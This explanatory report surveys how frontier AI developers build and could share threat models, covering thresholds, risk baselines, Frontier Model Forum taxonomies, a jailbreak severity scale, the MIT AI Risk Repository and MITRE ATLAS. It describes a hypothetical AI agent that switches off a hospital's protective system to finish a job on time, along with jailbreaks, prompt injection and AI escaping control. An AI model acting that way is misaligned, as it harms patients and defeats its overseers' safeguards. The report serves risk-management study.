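# Shared and standardized threat models for frontier AI: proposals, precedents and risks

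## What an AI threat model records and what developers could share

An AI threat model is a written account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. It records who or what would cause the harm, the steps and capabilities involved, and the result. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable, write threat models for dangers like biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. They test new AI models against these accounts and use the results to decide whether to release them and with what safeguards.

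Each company does most of this work alone and publishes an outline of it in a frontier framework, a policy that sets out the severe risks the company assesses, the thresholds it uses and the safeguards it applies. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve frameworks existed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Various proposals would have developers share part of this work. The most modest would standardize the names of the risks, and the most ambitious would create a shared library, a maintained and versioned collection of threat models that several developers use.

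### The parts of a threat model

Threat modeling comes from computer security and national security. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, advises companies to start from the worst outcomes and work back to detailed scenarios. For example, a moderately skilled criminal group might use an AI agent, a model that can operate software and carry out long tasks by itself, to disrupt a hospital network and demand a ransom.

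The first part is the actor, and "moderately skilled" is too vague a description to base a test on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The hospital group might be five people who can run existing attack tools but cannot write new ones, know little about hospital systems, and have some rented servers, $50,000 and two months.

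The actor can also be the AI system itself. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests AI agents that have no malicious aim but may, under pressure such as a shortage of time, choose a forbidden action as the quickest way to their goal. In the hospital version, an agent that maintains the hospital's network switches off a protective system to finish a job on time. The target and the damage could be the same as in the criminal case, but the safeguards would have to differ, because a model that refuses every request from criminals could still do this.

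The threat model then records the target, here a hospital network with a stated level of defence, and the steps of the attack. The group gets in, spreads from machine to machine, disables the patient records and their backups, and demands money. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. Attackers need the capability at particular steps, and the Frontier Model Forum tells developers to look for bottlenecks, which are the steps that now stop attackers and where AI help would matter most. If such groups can already buy stolen passwords but usually get stuck inside an unfamiliar network, a model that can find its way around the network would help them far more than one that helps them get in.

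The outcome is the damage, such as two weeks without electronic records at three hospitals. The assumptions are the conditions the scenario depends on, for example that the attackers can reach the backups from the main network and can get an account with the AI company.

The last element is the risk baseline, the state of the world against which a developer measures a model's uplift. Uplift is the extra help the model gives a person towards a harmful goal. Developers choose different baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 for biological and chemical threats. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline alone can determine the result.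 A new model may help the hospital group enormously compared with the tools of 2021, but add almost nothing to what the group could already do with today's models.

### From threat model to release decision

In its threat modelling, Google analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It uses this analysis to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to further assessment or stronger safeguards. Google defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for the corresponding harm to become possible.

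Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" that test the scenarios from its threat modelling. It also sets an alert threshold, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach the capability threshold between two full assessments. After an alert, staff and outside experts judge how close the model is to the capability threshold and plan a response, usually safeguards. If the model has reached that threshold, Google then assesses the remaining risk and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body decides whether to release the model.

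For the hospital group, the capability threshold might be a model's ability to help such a group get from one stolen password to control of a defended network. The test would use a simulated network. Completing most of the route with a few hints might trigger an alert, and the safeguards might include identity checks on users and monitoring for attack traffic. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company uses threat models again at this last stage, to judge how likely severe harm is in actual use with its safeguards taken into account.

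The wording of a threshold can strongly affect how a developer handles a model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, in August 2026, early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, were strong enough that the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It acted on test results, expert judgement and a written description of a dangerous ability, although nobody had used Astra in an attack.

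Thresholds also change when threat models do. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". Because thresholds depend on threat models, a mistake in the threat model carries over into the threshold, the test and the release decision, and later steps may not reveal it.

### Four levels of sharing

Developers could share this work at four levels, each more specific than the one before. The lowest is a risk taxonomy, an ordered list of kinds of risk with names and definitions but without the steps by which each comes about. The hospital case would fall under an entry such as this:

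> *Cyber offence* is the use of an AI model to carry out or assist attacks on computer systems, including those of essential services such as hospitals.

A common taxonomy lets readers check whether two developers cover the same risk. Each developer still chooses the actor, steps, test and threshold, so two companies can both list "cyber offence" but differ on all four.

The second level is a common template, a fixed set of fields that every developer fills in with its own threat models. One developer's entry might look like this:

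| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Five criminals; can run existing attack tools; $50,000 and two months |
| Target | Regional hospital network with ordinary defences |
| Steps | Entry, spread, disabling of records and backups, ransom demand |
| Capability needed | Finding a way through an unfamiliar network without human guidance |
| Outcome | Two weeks without electronic records at three hospitals |
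| Assumptions | Attackers can reach the backups; the group can get an account |
| Risk baseline | Tools available in 2021 |

The template makes disagreements between developers visible. If another developer writes "a lone novice" in the first row and "tools available today" in the last, a reader can see why its results look more reassuring. But the template doesn't remove the difference, since both companies can fill in every field and still test for different attacks.

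A reference scenario removes it by fixing the content. One body issues a specified chain of events, and every developer assesses its models against it:

> Five people with the stated skills have $50,000 and 60 days to attack a simulated network of three hospitals, built to a published design. They start with one stolen staff password. The testers report how many of the four steps this group completes with the model, and how many a matched group completes with the tools of 2021.

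Different companies now use their tests to answer the same question. Each developer still decides how hard to push its model in the test, and any model looks safe if it isn't pushed hard. The developer also decides what result is too dangerous for release. The definition requires "one body". Google mentions "reference scenarios" in its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but these are part of Google's own framework, and no other developer has to use them.

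The fourth level is a risk model, a scenario broken into steps with estimated probabilities and losses, so that it yields a figure for risk. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, take the idea from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident step by step. The following figures for the hospital case are invented, to show the arithmetic. Suppose that such groups make 40 attempts a year. With the tools of 2021, 30% of attempts get in, 40% of those spread through the network, and 50% of those disable both records and backups:

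40 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.4 successful attacks a year

At $30 million an attack, the expected loss is $72 million a year. Suppose the model raises the chance of entry to 40% and the chance of spreading to 60%:

40 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.8 successful attacks a year

The expected loss doubles to $144 million, and the risk that the model adds is $72 million a year.

Developers can compare such a figure across companies and against a limit. Campos and colleagues want each company to state a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company can then use the risk model to calculate, from that limit and a model's test scores, how strong the safeguards must be at minimum.

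However, the figure is only as good as the estimates behind it, and small disagreements about them can change it a lot. A second developer that puts the chance of spreading at 50% instead of 60% gets an added risk of $48 million, a third less. The baseline matters even more. If rival models already give criminals a 40% chance of entry and a 50% chance of spreading, the new model adds only $24 million of risk compared with today's tools. A shared risk model could set these numbers for all developers, for instance through the structured expert surveys that Campos and colleagues suggest. Each developer would then mainly need to measure its own model and decide how much risk to accept.

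### How far published frameworks agree

Developers already agree fairly well on which threat models to name. METR found that the most common ones across the twelve frameworks were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, and all twelve describe safeguards for released models. Fewer frameworks cover other threats. Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

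The frameworks differ more in their details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that risks, threat models and thresholds vary between them. Cyber thresholds name different actors and targets, and thresholds for automated research use different units of measurement. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether AI progress has doubled in speed for related reasons. Google asks whether a model could do the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities. OpenAI's lower threshold, as METR quotes it, is a model equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineering assistant. Each company measures against its own staff, so outsiders cannot convert one company's threshold into another's.

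In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. They also calculated that a framework matching the best company's score on each criterion would score 54%, triple the median.

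The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, which may be better or worse than what they do. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues. Both papers come from SaferAI, a research organisation that also helped write one of the twelve frameworks scored, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Despite these limits, the 54% suggests that companies could improve a good deal by copying one another but would still fall far short of the standard.

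Threat models are one of the weaker parts of what AI companies publish about safety. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and that no company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic's policy at the time had neither a list of risk scenarios nor complete risk models. Anthropic's current policy requires regular risk reports that specify the relevant threat models.

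### Two complaints and a worry

The first complaint behind the proposals is that nobody can compare developers' results. Many thresholds depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that this vagueness may hamper comparison between companies. The problem also affects developers' own decisions. When Google assesses the risk of a release, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same capability level with weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add less danger. Anthropic must analyse its competitors' capabilities and safeguards if it relies on a similar argument while industry-wide risk is high. Neither company can do this well without a way to translate a rival's test results into its own terms.

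The second complaint is that a dozen companies each pay experts to describe much the same attacks, and then describe their work again for different regulators. OpenAI keeps two overlapping documents, its Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designed to meet Californian and European rules. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from a policy research institute, offers companies a single report format to suit three regulatory frameworks. It is harder to tell how much effort a shared library of threat models would save, because companies publish too little of their threat modelling for outsiders to see how much of it overlaps.

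The main worry is that developers who share threat models would also share the errors in them. Suppose the official hospital scenario begins, as above, with a stolen staff password, but real groups get in through the company that services the hospital's scanners. Every developer would test its models on the wrong attack and pass. This is a correlated blind spot, a danger that several developers miss because they rely on the same source. It is less likely when each developer writes its own scenarios, because one of them may think of the scanners. But developers working separately can still all miss a risk. Stelling and colleagues looked in all twelve frameworks for a commitment to search for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and no company scored above 10%.

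## The Frontier Model Forum's common account of cyber and biological threats

The Frontier Model Forum is the main place where leading American developers compare their threat models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, described it to a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* as an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying. Its six members are half of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR surveyed. Cohere, xAI and G42 are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer.

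The Forum's three tasks are to develop good practice for the industry, advance the science of AI safety, and share information among companies and governments. Shared threat models could serve all three, though they are not a separate task. In the same testimony, Meserole asked for cyber tests built around realistic threat models, because the most important question is whether an ability measured in the abstract leads to real security risks.

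So far the Frontier Model Forum has mainly documented what its members already do. In September 2026 its *Publications* page listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, including surveys of members' frameworks, taxonomies of tests and safeguards, and descriptions of thresholds that members share. The page listed no template that members must fill in and no library of scenarios. The Forum therefore offers a shared taxonomy and advice on what a threat model should contain, but each member still writes its own.

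Tests of frontier models differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, so shared taxonomies are needed. For biology, the Forum went a little further in December 2024 and divided the making and use of a biological weapon into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. Two companies can use this list to tell at least whether their tests concern the same stage. The Forum said its next step was to map specific threat models onto this taxonomy to find gaps in the tests. Nearly two years later, no title on its publications list indicated such a mapping.

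### Which risks belong in a framework

Companies' frontier frameworks cover only a few of the many AI risks they face. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for inclusion. The model must add to the danger beyond what search engines and other existing tools already make possible. The harm must be severe and large in scale, meaning many people hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost, which is close to the figure the UK's National Risk Register uses for a catastrophe. There must be a credible, even if unlikely, path to the harm. Finally, the harm could be sudden or irreversible, which would leave developers little time to react.

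These features exclude many threats. The ransom attack on three hospitals is credible and sudden, but at $30 million it is roughly a thousand times too small. Such attacks would qualify only if a model let many groups carry them out at about the same time. Slow harms also fit poorly. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, but a gradual loss of trust in public information does not happen at a single moment.

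In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum saw a consensus forming on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that act against human intentions and systems that automate AI research. Every member's framework covered at least two of them. Autonomous behaviour is the least settled, because it has no historical cases from which to build a threat model. For cyberattacks and weapons, the Forum recommends combining two approaches: starting from a past disaster and asking how AI would have changed it, and starting from a model's abilities and asking how someone might misuse them.

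The members also use two kinds of threshold in turn. Once a model crosses what the Forum calls an enabling capability threshold, the company applies an acceptable training or deployment threshold to decide whether the risk is low enough with safeguards in place. In the hospital case, a model that can guide criminals through a defended network might still be fit for release if the company can reliably detect and block such use. Two companies can therefore agree that a model has dangerous capabilities but disagree about whether to release it.

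### The dispute over risk baselines

Developers who agree on a threat can still disagree about what to compare a model with. A company can use a fixed reference point, such as 2023, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a static historical standard. It can also use marginal risk assessment, which asks what the model adds to whatever is available today.

The marginal approach can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an amateur group has a 20% chance of carrying out some attack with the tools of 2023, and that companies accept any model that raises this chance by at most 5 percentage points. Five companies then release models one after another, and each model adds 4 points to what the group could do with the one before. Every model passes, and the group's chance of success ends at 40%. Measured against the 2023 baseline, the second model would have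 failed, because the total increase had reached 8 points. The Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". An irresponsible developer can speed it up by releasing a dangerous model, which raises the baseline for everyone else.

The same example also supports an argument against a fixed baseline. If a careful company holds back the second model and a rival releases one just as capable, attackers will use the rival's, and the careful company will have lost customers without protecting anyone. The Forum doubts that companies can keep to a fixed standard for long unless it is adopted across the industry or in an international agreement. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 becomes less informative every year.

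As of June 2025, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared their models with what was then available. Microsoft included models whose weights anyone can download in that comparison. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning harms that people could not cause with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Anthropic instead used a fixed 2023 baseline.

Anthropic's approach overlapped with those of other developers, though. Anthropic used 2023 as its baseline for judging how dangerous a model was before safeguards, and OpenAI also had a fixed baseline for biology. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguard requirements if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, but it promised in that case to stay more cautious than the competitor and to press for regulation. OpenAI could similarly adjust its safeguards after a rival's release if it confirmed that doing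 so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change and remained better protected than the rival. Google made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopted them.

Most of this still holds. The baselines that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now use all leave out today's AI models, and Google and Anthropic can still consider competitors' conduct in later decisions. Anthropic has changed its example for 2023 from that year's online resources to that year's best AI models. As of January 2026, Amazon's cyber threshold referred to publicly available research and tools.

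Much of the dispute goes away once fixed and moving baselines are treated as answers to different questions. A fixed baseline shows how far AI has changed what attackers can do, which governments and hospitals need to know even if no single company is to blame. A moving baseline shows what one release would change. Companies already use both. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained its downloadable model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's own o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. A common template could ask for both comparisons, which would make risk creep visible. The remaining disagreement would be about how much a rival's carelessness excuses.

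### Six cyber thresholds and one hypothetical model

In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum lists seven components of threat modelling. Four cover parts of a threat model described earlier, such as the kill chain and the assumptions. To develop scenarios, the report suggests studying past disasters, such as the NotPetya malware attack, and holding workshops with security specialists. The other three components tie the threat model to evidence by calling on companies to use industry data on how attackers break in, match each threat model to particular tests, and revise it in response to incidents and new research.

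This advice is sound, but it concerns method, so six companies could follow all of it and still have six different threat models. Even matching threats to tests leaves much unresolved. For the hospital case, a developer would probably choose a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent tries to move from machine to machine. The Forum notes that such ranges often have no defenders, so a model that succeeds in one might fail against a hospital whose staff notice the intrusion.

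The members' thresholds are more alike. According to the Forum, they are typically variations on two ideas. One is non-expert uplift, where the model significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is the autonomous attack, which an AI system carries out from beginning to end without human intervention.

A hypothetical model that falls between these two phrases can test how much the members agree on what they mean. The model helps a moderately skilled person, with a degree-level understanding of hacking, to find serious software flaws that nobody knew about and that public tools miss. The person must still write the exploit (the code that takes advantage of a flaw), break into the target and do the damage without the model. Today's best models can do considerably more than this. The table applies the members' thresholds as they stood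 in January 2026. The last column supposes that the model also writes working exploits automatically but still cannot run a whole attack.

| Company | What the model must do, in short | Does the example cross? | And with automatic exploits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help to find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Arguable | Probably |
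| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Depends on a harm estimate | Depends on a harm estimate |
| Meta | Take over a well-protected corporate network automatically; or find and exploit critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them; or enable fraud on a large scale | No | Possibly |
| Microsoft ("High") | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Probably | Probably |
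| OpenAI ("High") | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Probably not | Yes |

Amazon's threshold describes almost exactly this user, but the model doesn't cross it because a model must both help find the flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta requires automation in both of its thresholds for break-ins. OpenAI's examples require it too, although the word "including" in its full text leaves some room for a stricter reading. Microsoft's "High" level fits best, because Microsoft names the discovery of new flaws as one way a model could give meaningful help.

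Anthropic's wording can be read either way. It mentions the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains", which are series of previously unknown flaws that an attacker uses together. Finding single flaws is a step towards that, and whether it "significantly" enhances an attack is a matter of judgement. Applying Google DeepMind's wording requires an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do, as well as a description of the model.

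So the same model would probably trigger extra safeguards at Microsoft, but probably not at Amazon, Meta or OpenAI. With one further ability, it would also trigger them at Amazon and OpenAI, and perhaps at Meta. In practice the companies would not decide on the wording of their thresholds alone. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to combine several tests and other evidence, and a cautious company may add safeguards before a model reaches its threshold. Still, two companies may mean very different things when they say that a model is below the cyber threshold.

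The tests differ even more than the thresholds. The Forum lists nine public cyber benchmarks that its members cite, and seven appear in only one company's documents. None appears in all six companies' documents. The two most widely cited are SWE-bench Verified, which measures general software engineering, and Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Meserole told the subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every Cybench task by April 2026. Cybench can therefore no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Companies also give their models different tools and instructions during tests, and the Forum acknowledges that this makes results hard to compare. A shared scenario would have to specify these tools and instructions as well as how the attack unfolds.

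### Novices in biology, and the missing expert hackers

The members reached a similar agreement on biology earlier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defines the core threshold as whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Members again differ on the details. As of May 2025, Amazon referred to non-experts in the subject. Anthropic assumed basic scientific or technical training, funding and up to a year of work. Meta described small cells of people with low or moderate skill. A test with complete beginners would suit Amazon's threshold but might miss the danger Anthropic had in mind.

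The Forum treats the biological threshold mainly as a trigger for closer study. Someone with the knowledge to cause harm still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, so a model that crosses the threshold may still add little danger. For the same reason, the Forum wants developers to consider the whole supply chain, including protections unrelated to AI.

Several companies also set biological thresholds for models that could help experts. Microsoft and OpenAI asked whether a model could help a specialist develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic had a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes.

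For cyberattacks, such thresholds are rare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, such as state hacking groups, even though these may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that the omission might be acceptable because such attackers can already do much of the work themselves, so may gain less from the models at first, and because they may pay more attention to international norms.

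This omission is not a correlated blind spot in the strict sense, because the companies know about the danger. The Forum has described it in public, and the same companies' biological thresholds show that they can write a threshold for experts. Microsoft's "Critical" cyber level includes a well-resourced expert who attacks hardened targets. Other thresholds, such as Meta's and OpenAI's, name no attacker, so they cover use by state groups as well. The companies also did not copy the omission from the Forum, whose report surveyed frameworks they had already written.

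It looks more like a choice, and the reasons for it are weak. The argument from norms should apply more strongly to biological weapons, which nearly every state has renounced by treaty, than to hacking, which many states practise. Yet biology is where companies set thresholds for experts. The argument that skilled attackers gain little is also weaker than it was. By June 2026, according to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents for reconnaissance, break-ins, movement through networks and data theft. This shows that capable attackers find the agents worth using, though not how much the agents helped.

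The choice of a novice threshold affects what developers measure. A study that compares beginners with and without a model can show that the model teaches them to attack a company, but not that it lets a team of experts attack fifty companies in the time they used to need for one. The Forum also leaves open how to weigh a small benefit to many novices against a large benefit to one attacker. Because the Forum has called the novice threshold a consensus, a company writing its first framework may simply adopt it. The omission of expert attackers could then spread from the Forum's account to new frameworks and become a blind spot, although it did not start as one.

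### Private exchange and a public scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's members do not publish everything they share. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page defines vulnerabilities as weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats as attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, and capabilities of concern as abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. A full threat model of an attack on a hospital falls outside the first two categories, though a company might share part of it under the third.

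The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and accompanying test data on how models should answer cyber and biology questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. It planned to develop other materials too sensitive to publish and to try out the exchange with non-member frontier developers.

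This arrangement could produce a private library of threat models. There is good reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of the step at which attackers now fail would also help attackers. But outside experts who cannot see the library could not point out a missing scenario, and half the companies with frontier frameworks would have no access unless the Forum let them in. The members are also competitors, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what they may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law.

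The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0 of the Forum's newest shared tool, a public scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, November 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. The scale combines scores in four categories: how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. A company can use the result to repair the most dangerous failures first.

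The four categories closely resemble those in a draft Anthropic had published a few months earlier. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on that draft on 3 July. The draft adds the four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. The highest score for capability gain includes jailbreaks that significantly speed up experts' work, so this draft, at least, takes skilled attackers into account.

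The draft also uses a moving baseline, unlike Anthropic's policy on weapons. Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before other tools could would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That comparison is right for deciding what to repair this week, but it would be a poor way to track how much AI has helped attackers since 2021.

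A severity scale is much less than a shared threat model, since it rates failures already found and doesn't identify which attacks to expect. But the Frontier Model Forum is treating the scale more rigorously than its thresholds in one respect, because it plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. The phrase "significant uplift" has had no comparable test, though the hypothetical model above suggests how one might turn out. The Forum is taking public comments on the scale until 21 December 2026.

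## Risk repositories and attack catalogues as a common vocabulary

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomies cover a few severe risks that its members already worry about. Other organisations have compiled much longer lists that anyone can use. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects AI risks that other authors have named, from biased hiring software to biological weapons. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems. Both have maintainers and numbered versions, which a shared library would need, but an entry in either contains much less than a threat model.

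### How the MIT repository combines 74 lists

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) looked for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks. Their April 2024 search found more than 17,000 records. Software that learned from the researchers' choices put the most promising records first, and the researchers stopped reading when relevant ones no longer turned up. They kept 43 documents. Experts and members of the public later recommended 122 more, of which 31 met the criteria.

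The researchers copied each risk from these 74 documents word for word, with its page number, producing 1,725 entries. An entry can be a broad category, such as privacy risks, or a narrow item within one, and entries from different documents can describe much the same danger.

Two taxonomies classify the entries. The causal taxonomy sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. Both hospital cases arise after release, but the ransom gang's harm is human-caused and intentional, while the harm from the maintenance agent that switches off a protective system to finish its job is AI-caused and unintentional. These are the two most common combinations in the repository, at 18% and 14% of entries.

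The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The gang belongs in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and the agent probably belongs in the one for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The researchers built each taxonomy by trying to sort the entries with an existing scheme and changing its categories until the entries fitted.

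The most useful finding is that the average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. Only 7% of documents include risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues recommend that developers use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. A company that relied on one published list instead would probably overlook most of the subdomains.

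A common vocabulary also requires different people to apply it in the same way. A single reviewer classified each entry, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks as they do. The numbering also differs between the paper and the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so an auditor who refers to "risk 4.2" could mean either of two subdomains. The paper uses 4.2 for cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 for fraud, while the website reverses the two numbers.

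### MITRE ATLAS and its rivals

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers attack computer networks. Both consist of tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Case studies describe real incidents or research exercises as a series of techniques.

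ATLAS had 16 tactics and about 101 techniques in May 2026, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. Only two of the tactics are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access the attacker has to a model, since someone with its weights can do far more than someone who can only send it questions. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

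The catalogue is growing fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025, and MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. Outsiders can propose entries. The September release included a case study submitted by a user, as well as techniques that MITRE and the security company Zenity developed for attacking AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new tools for submitting proposals but not the criteria for accepting them. The criteria do not seem very strict, because a technique can be included without having been used against a real victim. MITRE grades each technique by the evidence for it, and the grade "feasible" requires only that the technique has worked in research.

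Sixteen organisations contributed to the latest phase of this work, including five banks and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Microsoft is the only contributor with a frontier framework. ATLAS therefore mainly reflects the needs of organisations that use AI and have to defend it.

For these defenders, MITRE is turning parts of the catalogue into something closer to reference scenarios. Its staff and partners wrote instructions and code for attacking a company's chatbot with prompt injection, which hides commands in the text a model reads. MITRE (2026) also mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to find the techniques attackers depend on. This resembles the Frontier Model Forum's search for bottlenecks, though MITRE looks for the steps where defenders can best stop an attack.

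Other companies have responded to gaps in ATLAS by writing their own taxonomies. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques and 25 kinds of harmful content. It compares Cisco's taxonomy with ATLAS and others on seven dimensions and gives Cisco's a "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS gets a "No" for systems with several agents or tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents three months earlier. Cisco's taxonomy is useful because it covers both harmful content and technical attacks, which attackers combine, but it also gives everyone else one more vocabulary to translate.

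### Attacks on AI and attacks made with it

An attacker could tamper with the AI system a hospital uses to read scans so that it misses tumours, or could use a different AI model to break into the hospital's network. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of attack "effect on model" and the second "effect on world". ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, while frontier developers' threat models mostly cover harm done with them.

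To fill this gap, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Ee and colleagues worked, proposed two changes in October 2023. It wanted MITRE, the Frontier Model Forum or developers to reorganise ATLAS around tactics specific to AI, such as compromising a model's training, and to build a common catalogue of the ways people could use frontier models to cause harm. The catalogue would combine real incidents with what research suggests is possible. IAPS also proposed that the catalogue's owners consider limiting access so that attackers could not use it as a manual.

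Three years later, part of this exists. ATLAS is much larger, but 14 of its 16 tactics still come from ATT&CK. ATT&CK itself now also covers harm done with AI. MITRE's entry *Query Public AI Services* describes attackers who use chatbots to gather information about a target, such as its staff, technology and business partners. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and more techniques that use AI. It is unclear whether the IAPS proposal influenced any of this.

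ATT&CK also differs from the proposal in important ways. It is public, and it covers hacking but not biology, where the nearest thing to a common catalogue is the Forum's list of six stages. It records what attackers have already done, which suits a hospital's security team, but a developer has to judge what people could do with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

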